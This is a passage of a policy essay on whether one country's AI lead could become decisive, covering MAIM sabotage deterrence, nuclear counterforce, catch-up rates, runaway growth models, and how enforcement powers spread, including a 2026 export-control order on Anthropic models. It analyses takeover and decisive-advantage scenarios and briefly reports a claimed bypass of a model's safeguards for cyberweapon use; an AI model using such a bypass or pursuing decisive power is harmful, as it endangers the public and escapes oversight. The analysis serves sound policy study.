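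They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

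That result depends heavily on scoring being left behind at 0. According to the paper, governments regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, yet the model scores it only one point below a race that might end in war or extinction. If being left behind scored −50 instead, a country would need to be about 86% sure of the other's restraint before restraining itself. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. So the model shows that agreement mostly requires good verification, but it doesn't establish that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma.

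Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That expectation looks less plausible now, since the companies closest to superintelligence also sell commercial AI.

Defenders of a democratic lead have a reply to each danger. On war, they can say that attacking American data centres would risk nuclear retaliation, and that a wide lead is safer than a close race in which both sides cut corners. Bauschard doubts that a wide lead is safer, because China might see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out. On control, Amodei's answer is to pace development, which works as long as the lead is large enough to allow slowing down. On democracy, he would have democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries,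 with no mass surveillance or propaganda aimed at their own people. That is a good rule, but the government would have to enforce it on itself.

Advocates of an order led by democracies can also give up the assumption that the lead must be decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue against a race for an overwhelming weapon, but they accept that a country can try to keep a general technological advantage without entering one. A coalition that was merely ahead, as the United States was in the 1950s, would give China less reason to attack and the coalition's leaders less power to abuse. It could offer members good terms and deter invasions. But it could not force China to stop building AI, and it would have to keep membership worthwhile to stop members from leaving.

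## The case that no lead will be decisive for long

Perhaps no one will ever gain an AI lead so large that other countries cannot refuse the leader's demands. People who hold this view expect rivals to attack the leader before it becomes too strong, deter it with nuclear weapons, or catch up. If any of these happens reliably, reaching advanced AI first will not lead to a world government or a world dictatorship, because nobody will keep the necessary power for long enough.

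### Attacking while it is still possible

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that states sometimes fail to agree on one, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is, because a state whose power is growing can't make a promise that will bind it later.

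Suppose two states are equally likely to win a war today, but one of them will be 90% likely to win next year. War would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. If the weakening state attacks now, it has an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, which is worth 40% of the total. If it waits, its rival can demand 72%, the value of a war to the rival by then, and leave it with 28%. Both would do better by splitting everything equally forever. But the rival would have no reason to respect an equal split next year, and even if it gave up everything it has this year, that would not make up for the weakening state's losses in all the years afterwards, so the weakening state attacks now.

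In Powell's model, suppose states care about the future nearly as much as the present. If war would destroy a share *d* of what is at stake, and the growing state's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, the other state attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war would destroy a fifth, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half or more, no rise is enough, because the chance can't rise by more than 100 points.

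By this rule, a state should not start a nuclear war over AI even if it was certain to fall behind. But if it would lose only 2% of what was at stake by wrecking a rival's training run, a shift of just over two percentage points would justify the sabotage. This probably overstates the case for sabotage, because a war in the model settles the matter permanently, while the owner of a wrecked data centre can rebuild it.

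### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that relies on cheap attacks of this kind. Under MAIM, any state that tries to get sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They would start by spying and covertly interfering with training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expects this, none of them tries. *Against racing to AGI* points out that such threats slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up.

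*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that frontier projects are easy targets. Their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily. Security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against all this, but doing so would slow its research.

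The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, though, a state acts before the rival's project succeeds, so it doesn't need to survive an attack first. The threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, but the comparison is less reassuring than they intend because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

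They want this arranged in advance, and recommend talks about which projects are unacceptable, agreed steps of escalation, inspections, and restraint in protecting AI projects against sabotage. The original proposal also called for building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. The arrangement would need to last only some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

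If it worked, several states would be able to stop rivals and none would have a decisive advantage. There would still be plenty of coercion, and countries too weak to sabotage anyone would have little say in it.

### Where sabotage could fail

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the thresholds for an attack are unclear and hard to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a threshold, the point at which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. They add that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid.

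This answer works well for a sudden event such as a blackout, but research is being automated gradually. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs while people still make many of the decisions, and there may be no single day on which the work becomes fully autonomous. An American official could sincerely believe that a lab was well short of the threshold while a Chinese official believed the lab had passed it months ago. They might also have little time to argue. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI critique, thinks autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections for that step range from months to years.

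Rivals also have to know what is happening. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, senior American officials from two administrations said they were surprised. A government might also see a rival buy many chips for an ordinary cloud service and wrongly conclude that the rival was close to superintelligence. China may be able to watch American labs more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones, because American labs have weak security and operate in an open society.

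Political scientists have studied this problem for conventional arms. Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, and few from economic growth. In *Known Unknowns*, he and Alexandre Debs show that if everyone can see such an investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If a state can hide the investment, its adversaries may attack on inconclusive evidence. The more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that were not arming. Debs and Monteiro's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Applied to AI, their result suggests that better sabotage could lead to more attacks on harmless data centres.

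Escalation is the other worry. Analysts at the RAND Corporation point out that a state loses about as much by halting its project as it would if rivals destroyed it, so it may as well carry on if there is any chance that the sabotage will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the project by making it divert resources to protecting itself. But this concedes that the threat may only delay a determined developer. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable.

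Fear of attack can also cause war. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which each government thinks the other is about to strike and decides it had better strike first. In Powell's model, if war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, two evenly matched states can't settle peacefully when attacking first gives either of them more than a 62.5% chance of winning. Powell also describes how a state can tire of paying indefinitely to deter a threat and go to war in the hope of eliminating it. Governments that had to watch and sabotage one another for decades might be tempted to do the same.

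Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take nearly the opposite approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and the country could keep making progress. This might discourage a surprise attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja would worry that rivals could see a heavily protected project as preparation for dominance.

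They also reply that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without their proposal. That is probably true, and it makes sabotage likely whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. But rivals can rule out a decisive lead only by stopping every serious attempt.

### What it would take to defeat nuclear retaliation

Even if sabotage fails, rivals with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy the leader's cities. To remove that threat, the leader would have to destroy the weapons before launch, block the launch orders, or intercept the missiles in flight.

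All of these are difficult, and it would probably have to combine them. Submarines in the deep ocean and missile launchers on trucks are hard to find. Cutting communications may not help, since British submarines carry sealed letters with the prime minister's instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. Intercepting the missiles that survive the first strike is hard too, because a single Russian Borei-class submarine can carry 96 warheads.

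If a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99% chance against each, and it could never rehearse the whole attack.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI would give any state enough confidence to try. Another reason for doubt, from Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), is that AI can help both the side that is searching and the side that is hiding, the latter for example by producing convincing decoys and false signals.

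On the other side, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. The calculation about launchers also assumes that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others', but a superintelligence that found one reliable way to track mobile launchers might find them all at once.

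*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. An actor with an AI lead would still have to put sensors in the ocean to track submarines, and build and test large numbers of interceptors for missile defence. A lead of six to twelve months might not be long enough to do this, unless the actor's AI could also speed up manufacturing enormously.

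*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the decision to launch a nuclear first strike with a race to AGI. In its model, an attacker weighs the value of winning against the damage from retaliation, given a probability π that the strike disarms the enemy. Leaving out the initial cost of the attack, winning must be worth at least (1 − π)/π times the damage. That is a ninth of the damage if the strike has a 90% chance of success, and nine times the damage if it has a 10% chance. The paper assumes that retaliation would not restrain the winner of an AGI race, because AGI would give the winner complete domination. People who expect nuclear deterrence to survive AGI reject that assumption, so the model can't settle whether they are right.

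Nuclear weapons protect a country against conquest much better than they protect its AI projects. Few governments would start a nuclear war because somebody had corrupted a training run, especially if they couldn't prove who did it. The leading actor might therefore leave every nuclear state's government in place and still keep all of them from building advanced AI. In that case, deterrence would prevent a world dictatorship but wouldn't stop one state from policing AI.

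### How quickly rivals catch up

Rivals don't need to hold out for long if they can soon match the leader's technology, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI "time horizons" on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours.

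At that rate, a lead of *L* months means a time horizon 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long. The table also shows the ratio for a doubling time of roughly seven months, which METR estimated in early 2025.

| Lead | Ratio at 3.6-month doubling | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours | Ratio at 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours | 1.8 |
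| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 102 | 16 minutes | 11 |

By Amodei's figures, the best American lab has perhaps twice the time horizon of its closest competitor, and the American lead of six to twelve months over Chinese models amounts to a time horizon three to ten times as long. That is a large gap, but a follower that keeps pace will have today's best capabilities within a year, so the leader has to use its advantage before then.

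The table also gives cause for concern, because a one-year lead now means a tenfold difference in task length, up from threefold. That difference does not correspond to any particular amount of military power. The leader might still be unable to find a submarine, or it might have just become able to break into the computers of a rival that can't yet defend them.

Anthropic and OpenAI separately developed the same dangerous ability, which they disclosed in December 2026. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was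 new and valid but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

If only one government had found such a weakness, it might have been able to read other countries' secrets for years. Here two competitors found weaknesses, and the newer American post-quantum standards, which are unaffected, already provide a defence. Both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. This is decent evidence that one lab will struggle to keep a discovery to itself. But both labs are American, so it is weaker evidence about whether China would catch up. It is also the kind of case that becomes public, whereas nobody else would know if one government had found a weakness and kept quiet.

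### How a small lead could grow

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a lead of a few months could give the United States or China a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja give the usual reply, that automated AI research could widen a small lead. In an economic version of this reply, the leader doesn't have to attack or threaten anyone.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth would then accelerate as the economy got larger. In recent history, an economy twice the size of another has usually stayed roughly twice the size when both grew at the same rate. Under accelerating growth, the larger economy would grow faster, so the ratio between them would keep rising.

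Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the follower with 40, and *k* is 0.001. At first the leader grows at 6% a year and the follower at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
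| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

The follower's output never falls and nearly triples overall, but the follower still becomes economically irrelevant, mostly in the last two years. If the two start with 52% and 48% of world output instead, the leader still reaches 99%, about two and a half years later. The equation gives infinite output soon after the last row, so some physical limit would have to slow growth before then. If that limit arrived in year 15, the follower would still have a seventh of world output.

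Copying would help the follower, but perhaps not enough to keep up. If the follower reproduced the leader's whole path exactly one year late, the leader would be only 15% larger in year 10, but two and a half times as large in year 16 and seven times as large in year 16.5. Rivals would have to shorten the delay as growth accelerated.

Real countries also trade, which lets the smaller ones grow together as a bloc. Forethought therefore thinks a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and if the American economy grew eightfold relative to all others, its share would be a little over 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half. They could stop trading with everyone else, though they would lose some output at first, because no country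 or bloc makes everything it needs.

Forethought finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to make new discoveries, while others can copy them, steal them, or buy the products and take them apart. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. For example, superintelligent American AI might instruct German factory workers to build robots, and those robots would be in Germany. Stopping such sales would take a large government effort and make the leading country poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks such restrictions are most likely if a group of allies wants to outgrow authoritarian states or if a small group has seized power in the leading country.

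On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected leaks to stop once AI systems replaced the people who know the secrets. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a big enough head start could then outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Forethought deliberately sets military intervention aside, but a country that expected to have only 1% of world output in a few years would have the motive for preventive attack that Powell describes.

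A lead could also become permanent if the leader claimed resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took most of the rest could stay ahead even after its rivals had copied all its technology. Forethought isn't sure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models the competition between a leader and a follower in more detail. The two differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and other capital they have. Better AI is easier to put to use, wider use produces data that improve the AI, and the income from using it pays for more hardware. Copying and market saturation narrow the gap. The model assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers, works reliably, and stays under control.

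Since nobody knows how strong these effects will be, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 20% of the simulations, the gap eventually closes. In roughly half of all simulations, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share was 39% to 46% with a 3-month head start and 58% to 62% with a 24-month head start, depending on how quickly investment could respond. In the remaining simulations, the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

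These results depend heavily on whether a lead in AI quality is assumed to widen by itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion. Sytsma let the number that controls this vary evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations, or roughly 2,500. The gap reached a hundredfold in 1,942 of those (nearly 80%), but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%). The overall figure of one-half therefore mostly reflects the range Sytsma chose. The model is good evidence that a small lead could become enormous if AI research feeds on itself, but little evidence that it would otherwise.

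A hundredfold advantage in income also doesn't guarantee the power to give others orders, as Sytsma stresses. The American economy is very roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. A country whose economy grew a hundredfold through superintelligent AI might have much better means of stopping such a program, but it would have to use its wealth to develop them while rivals watched.

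Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains. Without an intelligence explosion, the strongest response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases that would otherwise have reached one. With an intelligence explosion, it did so in only 12%, or about 25% if the follower acted earlier. A follower would therefore have to act while the lead was still small and nobody could be sure it would grow.

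## Does power over rivals grow into power over everything else?

If rivals fail to act in time, the leader ends up with sensors, inspectors and weapons that could be used for much more than stopping AI projects. Supporters of a pivotal act hope the leader will use them only to stop AI projects, and Bostrom's case for a narrow global authority depends on the same hope. Political theorists and historians give four reasons to doubt this: enforcing even one rule takes institutions, one task leads to the next, existing tools are easy to reuse, and emergency powers outlast emergencies.

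### From protection agency to minimal state

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described how institutions could grow out of enforcement. Anarchists held that any state must violate people's rights, and he tried to show how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes Nozick's hypothetical account, in which people without a government hire agencies to protect them. Customers don't want their agencies to fight each other, so the agencies agree on appeal courts and rules for settling disputes. Bigger agencies attract more customers, because a dispute between two clients of the same agency is easier to resolve. Eventually one agency or network of agencies becomes the "dominant protective association".

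A few people stay outside the association and enforce their own rights, sometimes by methods that might punish the innocent. The association forbids them to use those methods on its clients. It now has a near-monopoly on force but protects only those who pay. Nozick calls this an ultraminimal state. He then argues that the association owes compensation to anyone the ban disadvantages, because their methods might not have harmed anyone. The natural compensation is free or subsidised protection, which the association funds by charging its paying clients more. That makes it a minimal state, with police, courts and an income. Nozick thought no state with wider powers could be justified.

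An AI enforcer could go through similar steps. It would forbid foreign projects that had hurt nobody, because they might hurt someone later. It would need money, inspectors to find the projects, and some kind of court for developers who insisted that their project was safe. Countries that had given up their own AI would want something in return, such as medicines or military protection, and the coalition that Amodei proposes would offer both.

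The main objection to Nozick concerns the step at which the association forbids its competitors. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, traces it to an open letter that the anarchist Roy Childs sent Ayn Rand in 1969. If a citizen sets up a service that competes with the state's and the state closes it by force, the state is the aggressor. If the state lets the service operate, the state has no monopoly and so isn't a state. Nozick answers that the association may override a right as long as it compensates the person who holds it. But elsewhere in his book he treats rights as much stronger than that, and Warren concludes that Nozick's attempt to justify the state fails at every step.

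The compensation argument also has a gap that matters for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* point out that Nozick never worked out what the association owes a reliable agency that it shuts down only because the agency couldn't prove its reliability. A careful foreign lab that couldn't show an inspector that its system was safe would be in this position, and such labs might be common.

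These are objections to the association's right to rule, and it might rule anyway. The argument is also weak as a prediction, because the association could ignore its duty to compensate people. It would then have force over everyone but protect only its friends. The economist Murray Rothbard also objected, in an essay on Mises Daily, that no existing state began the way Nozick describes. So Nozick's steps are a decent guide to what a scrupulous enforcer would end up setting up. An unscrupulous one would still need the inspectors and the money, but not the courts.

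### Linked tasks, spare tools and crises

The political scientist Ernst Haas studied a different way that power can grow in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). In 1952 six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. A common market in steel does little good if railways charge more to carry foreign steel, so the authority had to deal with freight rates, which raised questions about wages, taxes and energy. Companies and unions that gained from the arrangement began to lobby to extend it. Haas called this process "spillover". Treaties on a common market and atomic energy followed in 1957.

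But spillover has stopped many times. The French parliament rejected a European army in 1954, and in 1965 Charles de Gaulle withdrew his ministers from Community meetings for about seven months, partly to avoid more majority voting. Haas himself later called the theory obsolete. Most members now share a currency, but they still set their own income taxes. The theory works best as a prediction that power will spread to whatever the first task needs, until it reaches something that governments care about and can refuse to give up. A limit on AI chips leads to rules on cloud rental and research, and to inspections of ordinary computers as dangerous training comes to need less computing power.

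Function creep can extend a power much further beyond its original purpose, because the new use can be unrelated to the old one. Suppose a surveillance network costs $1 billion to build and $1 million to adapt to each further use. Nobody would build it for a purpose worth $10 million, but once it exists, that purpose is worth pursuing. The American Social Security number began in 1936 as a way to record workers' earnings. In 1943 a presidential order required federal agencies to use it for any new system of permanent account numbers, and the tax authorities adopted it in the 1960s.

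A law can prevent a system built for one purpose from being used for another, even when the savings are obvious. Germany's toll gantries record lorries on its motorways, but the toll law bars the police from using those records, even in murder investigations.

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government power jumps during a war or depression and then falls, but not to where it would have been without the crisis. He called this a ratchet. American federal spending rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but fell back to between 11 and 12% by 1948, so nearly all of the increase in spending was temporary. However, employers began deducting income tax from wages in 1943, and they still do. Higgs cared more about this kind of authority than about spending. His theory predicts that power grows suddenly and that some of the growth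 lasts, though that part may be small or hard to notice. An enforcer that first used its capability in an AI emergency would start with whatever powers frightened people were willing to give it.

### Powers that spread

Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on September 14, 2001. It permits the president to use force against those he determines planned, authorised, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or harboured the people responsible. The White House had asked for authority to pre-empt any future terrorism, but Congress refused.

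Government lawyers then read the law as covering "associated forces", a phrase it doesn't contain. On that reading, presidents used it against al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and Somalia's al-Shabaab, which didn't exist in 2001. From 2014 they used it against Islamic State, which had publicly split from al-Qaeda months earlier. By 2016 the Congressional Research Service had found 37 occasions on which presidents relied on it, for actions in 14 countries. Barack Obama asked for a separate law against Islamic State in 2015, but Congress never voted on his draft and the fighting continued under the old one. This is a fairly clear case of function creep, since lawyers could reinterpret the law in a memo without the majority in Congress needed to replace it. Even so, the authorisation has remained a power to fight jihadist groups.

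The history of SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks, is more mixed. After the 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began to subpoena its records under emergency economic powers to trace terrorists' money. Newspapers revealed this in 2006. SWIFT then moved its European records out of American reach, so from 2010 the Treasury needed a treaty with the European Union to obtain them. The treaty limits searches to counter-terrorism, requires the EU's police agency to check each request, and lets independent overseers block searches. The Treasury's programme seems to have stayed within its purpose since then. But documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the National Security Agency was tapping SWIFT separately, so the treaty may have restrained only the Treasury.

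Governments also found they could cut banks off from the network. In March 2012 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect about 30 Iranian banks over Iran's nuclear programme, and SWIFT reconnected most of them in 2016 after the nuclear deal. After the United States withdrew from the deal, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again in November 2018, although the EU objected. In March 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks because of the invasion of Ukraine.

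The surveillance and the punishment had separate legal bases, and each European exclusion took a new decision by member governments, although people often describe this as one power growing from the first into the second. Both uses relied on a network that nearly every bank depends on. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that whoever controls such a hub can both watch the traffic and shut people out. A worldwide register of AI chips would be another such hub.

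### The export-control order of June 2026

American controls on AI hardware first targeted foreign rivals. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules aimed at China's semiconductor and supercomputer industries, which Berkeley Lab (2022) called unprecedented. The department could also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), officials had fairly regularly sent such letters to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from buyers in China who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction.

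On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls had never before restricted access to an AI model.

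Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, on military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. The other is a statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The order fitted both awkwardly because it applied to Canadians as well as Russians, and because someone who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model.

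The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought the bureau lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

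People disagree about whether the danger justified all this. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, described a way around Fable's safeguards that would let people use the model as a cyberweapon, and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said it had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other companies' public models could also find.

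Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. According to his letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". The emergency controls ended quickly but left behind a commitment wider than the original order, much as Higgs would expect.

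Other companies noticed. The president's June 2 executive order had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, recounts that on June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and that the administration cleared a broad release in July. The Center is a liberal advocacy group critical of this president, but the sequence of events is a matter of record.

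The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't have to. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The June order at least had a stated connection with foreign spies. Using the same power to secure a domestic company's cooperation is a different purpose, and officials moved to it in about four months without a new law.

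The bureau was doing less of its traditional work even as its power expanded against an American AI company. In May 2025 it had dropped a Biden administration framework for controlling AI chips worldwide, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" (quoted in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026)). When Kessler testified, it had not added any entity to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

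That changed in November 2026, when a new rule put restrictions on renting chips in overseas data centres to Chinese companies. The rule followed a scandal over a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

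This looks more like Haas's spillover. Banning sales to China made renting more attractive, and cloud rentals supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power, according to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that closing some loopholes makes others more important. The next may be data centres in Virginia, where Chinese customers could rent instead because the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. Each step still serves the original aim of holding China back, but a policy that began by restricting shipments to one country may end up regulating who can rent a computer in the United States.

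### Powers that stayed narrow or ended

The inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are the closest existing model for AI inspectors. Under the standard agreement, from the early 1970s, they check a country's nuclear material for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody is diverting it to weapons. They gained more powers after 1991, when it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while passing its inspections. A protocol agreed in 1997 lets them ask for more information, visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples. But each state decides whether to accept it, and Brazil and Argentina have long declined.

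The purpose of IAEA inspectors has not changed in half a century. In 1997, governments set up a separate organisation to verify a ban on chemical weapons, even though the IAEA already had trained inspectors, laboratories and a legal staff. With function creep, we would expect them to have expanded the IAEA's role instead, which would have been cheaper.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, it had to accept inspectors with far more intrusive rights than the IAEA usually has. The Security Council created a special commission in 1991 to dismantle Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. In January 1999, American officials told newspapers that American spies had worked undercover on the commission's teams. The commission closed that year. An AI enforcer that had beaten its rivals would probably resemble this commission more than the ordinary IAEA.

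In other cases a government has given up a power. From 1990 the American military deliberately degraded the GPS signal available to civilians, so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. Receivers could be wrong by 100 metres. Bill Clinton ended this in May 2000, and in 2007 the government decided to buy new satellites without the feature. By 2000 the degradation was achieving little, because ground stations broadcast corrections that cancelled most of the error. Civilian users were numerous and annoyed, and the military no longer needed to degrade the signal everywhere because it had learned to deny it in one region without degrading it elsewhere.

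Michael cited the old limits on exporting encryption as a precedent for using export controls on AI companies. That precedent is also a reason to expect such controls to shrink, because the government relaxed most of the encryption limits in January 2000. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption anyway, American companies were losing business, and an appeals court had ruled against part of the limits.

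### Why some powers spread and others don't

| Power | Who could widen it | What stood in the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 authorisation to use force | The president, by reinterpretation | Congress, if it could agree on a new law | Spread to new groups |
| SWIFT payment records | The Treasury alone, until 2010 | The EU treaty and its overseers | Stayed with counter-terrorism |
| Exclusion from SWIFT | EU governments, and Washington by threatening sanctions | Objections from member governments | Spread from Iran to Russia |
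| Export controls on AI | The Commerce Department, by private letter | Lawsuits, lobbying and lost sales | Spread from chips to models |
| Nuclear safeguards | Each inspected state, for itself | Any state's refusal | More access, same purpose |
| Degraded civilian GPS | The American government | Workarounds and civilian users | Ended in 2000 |
| Encryption export limits | The American government | Foreign competitors, industry and courts | Mostly ended in 2000 |

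Powers seem to spread most easily when one authority can widen them by reinterpreting its own mandate, and opponents must then pass a law or win a case to reverse the change. Requiring other parties' consent helps limit this spread, but it isn't enough because those parties may want the expansion too, as European governments did when they agreed to use SWIFT against Russia.

The GPS and encryption cases need a different explanation, since one government controlled each power and gave it up anyway. The reason seems to be that people had alternatives. They could correct the GPS signal or buy foreign encryption software, so the restrictions hurt American users and companies while doing less and less to stop anyone else. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls on AI models would likewise encourage buyers to switch and other countries to develop substitutes.

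This is a reason to doubt that a holder of a decisive lead would show restraint. Stopping rivals removes the alternatives, so the holder would not face the pressure that ended these two powers. Whether its power spreads also depends on the tool it uses to stop them. Equipment for measuring uranium has few other uses, but a system that can find any large computer and see what it is running would interest police forces and tax offices around the world.

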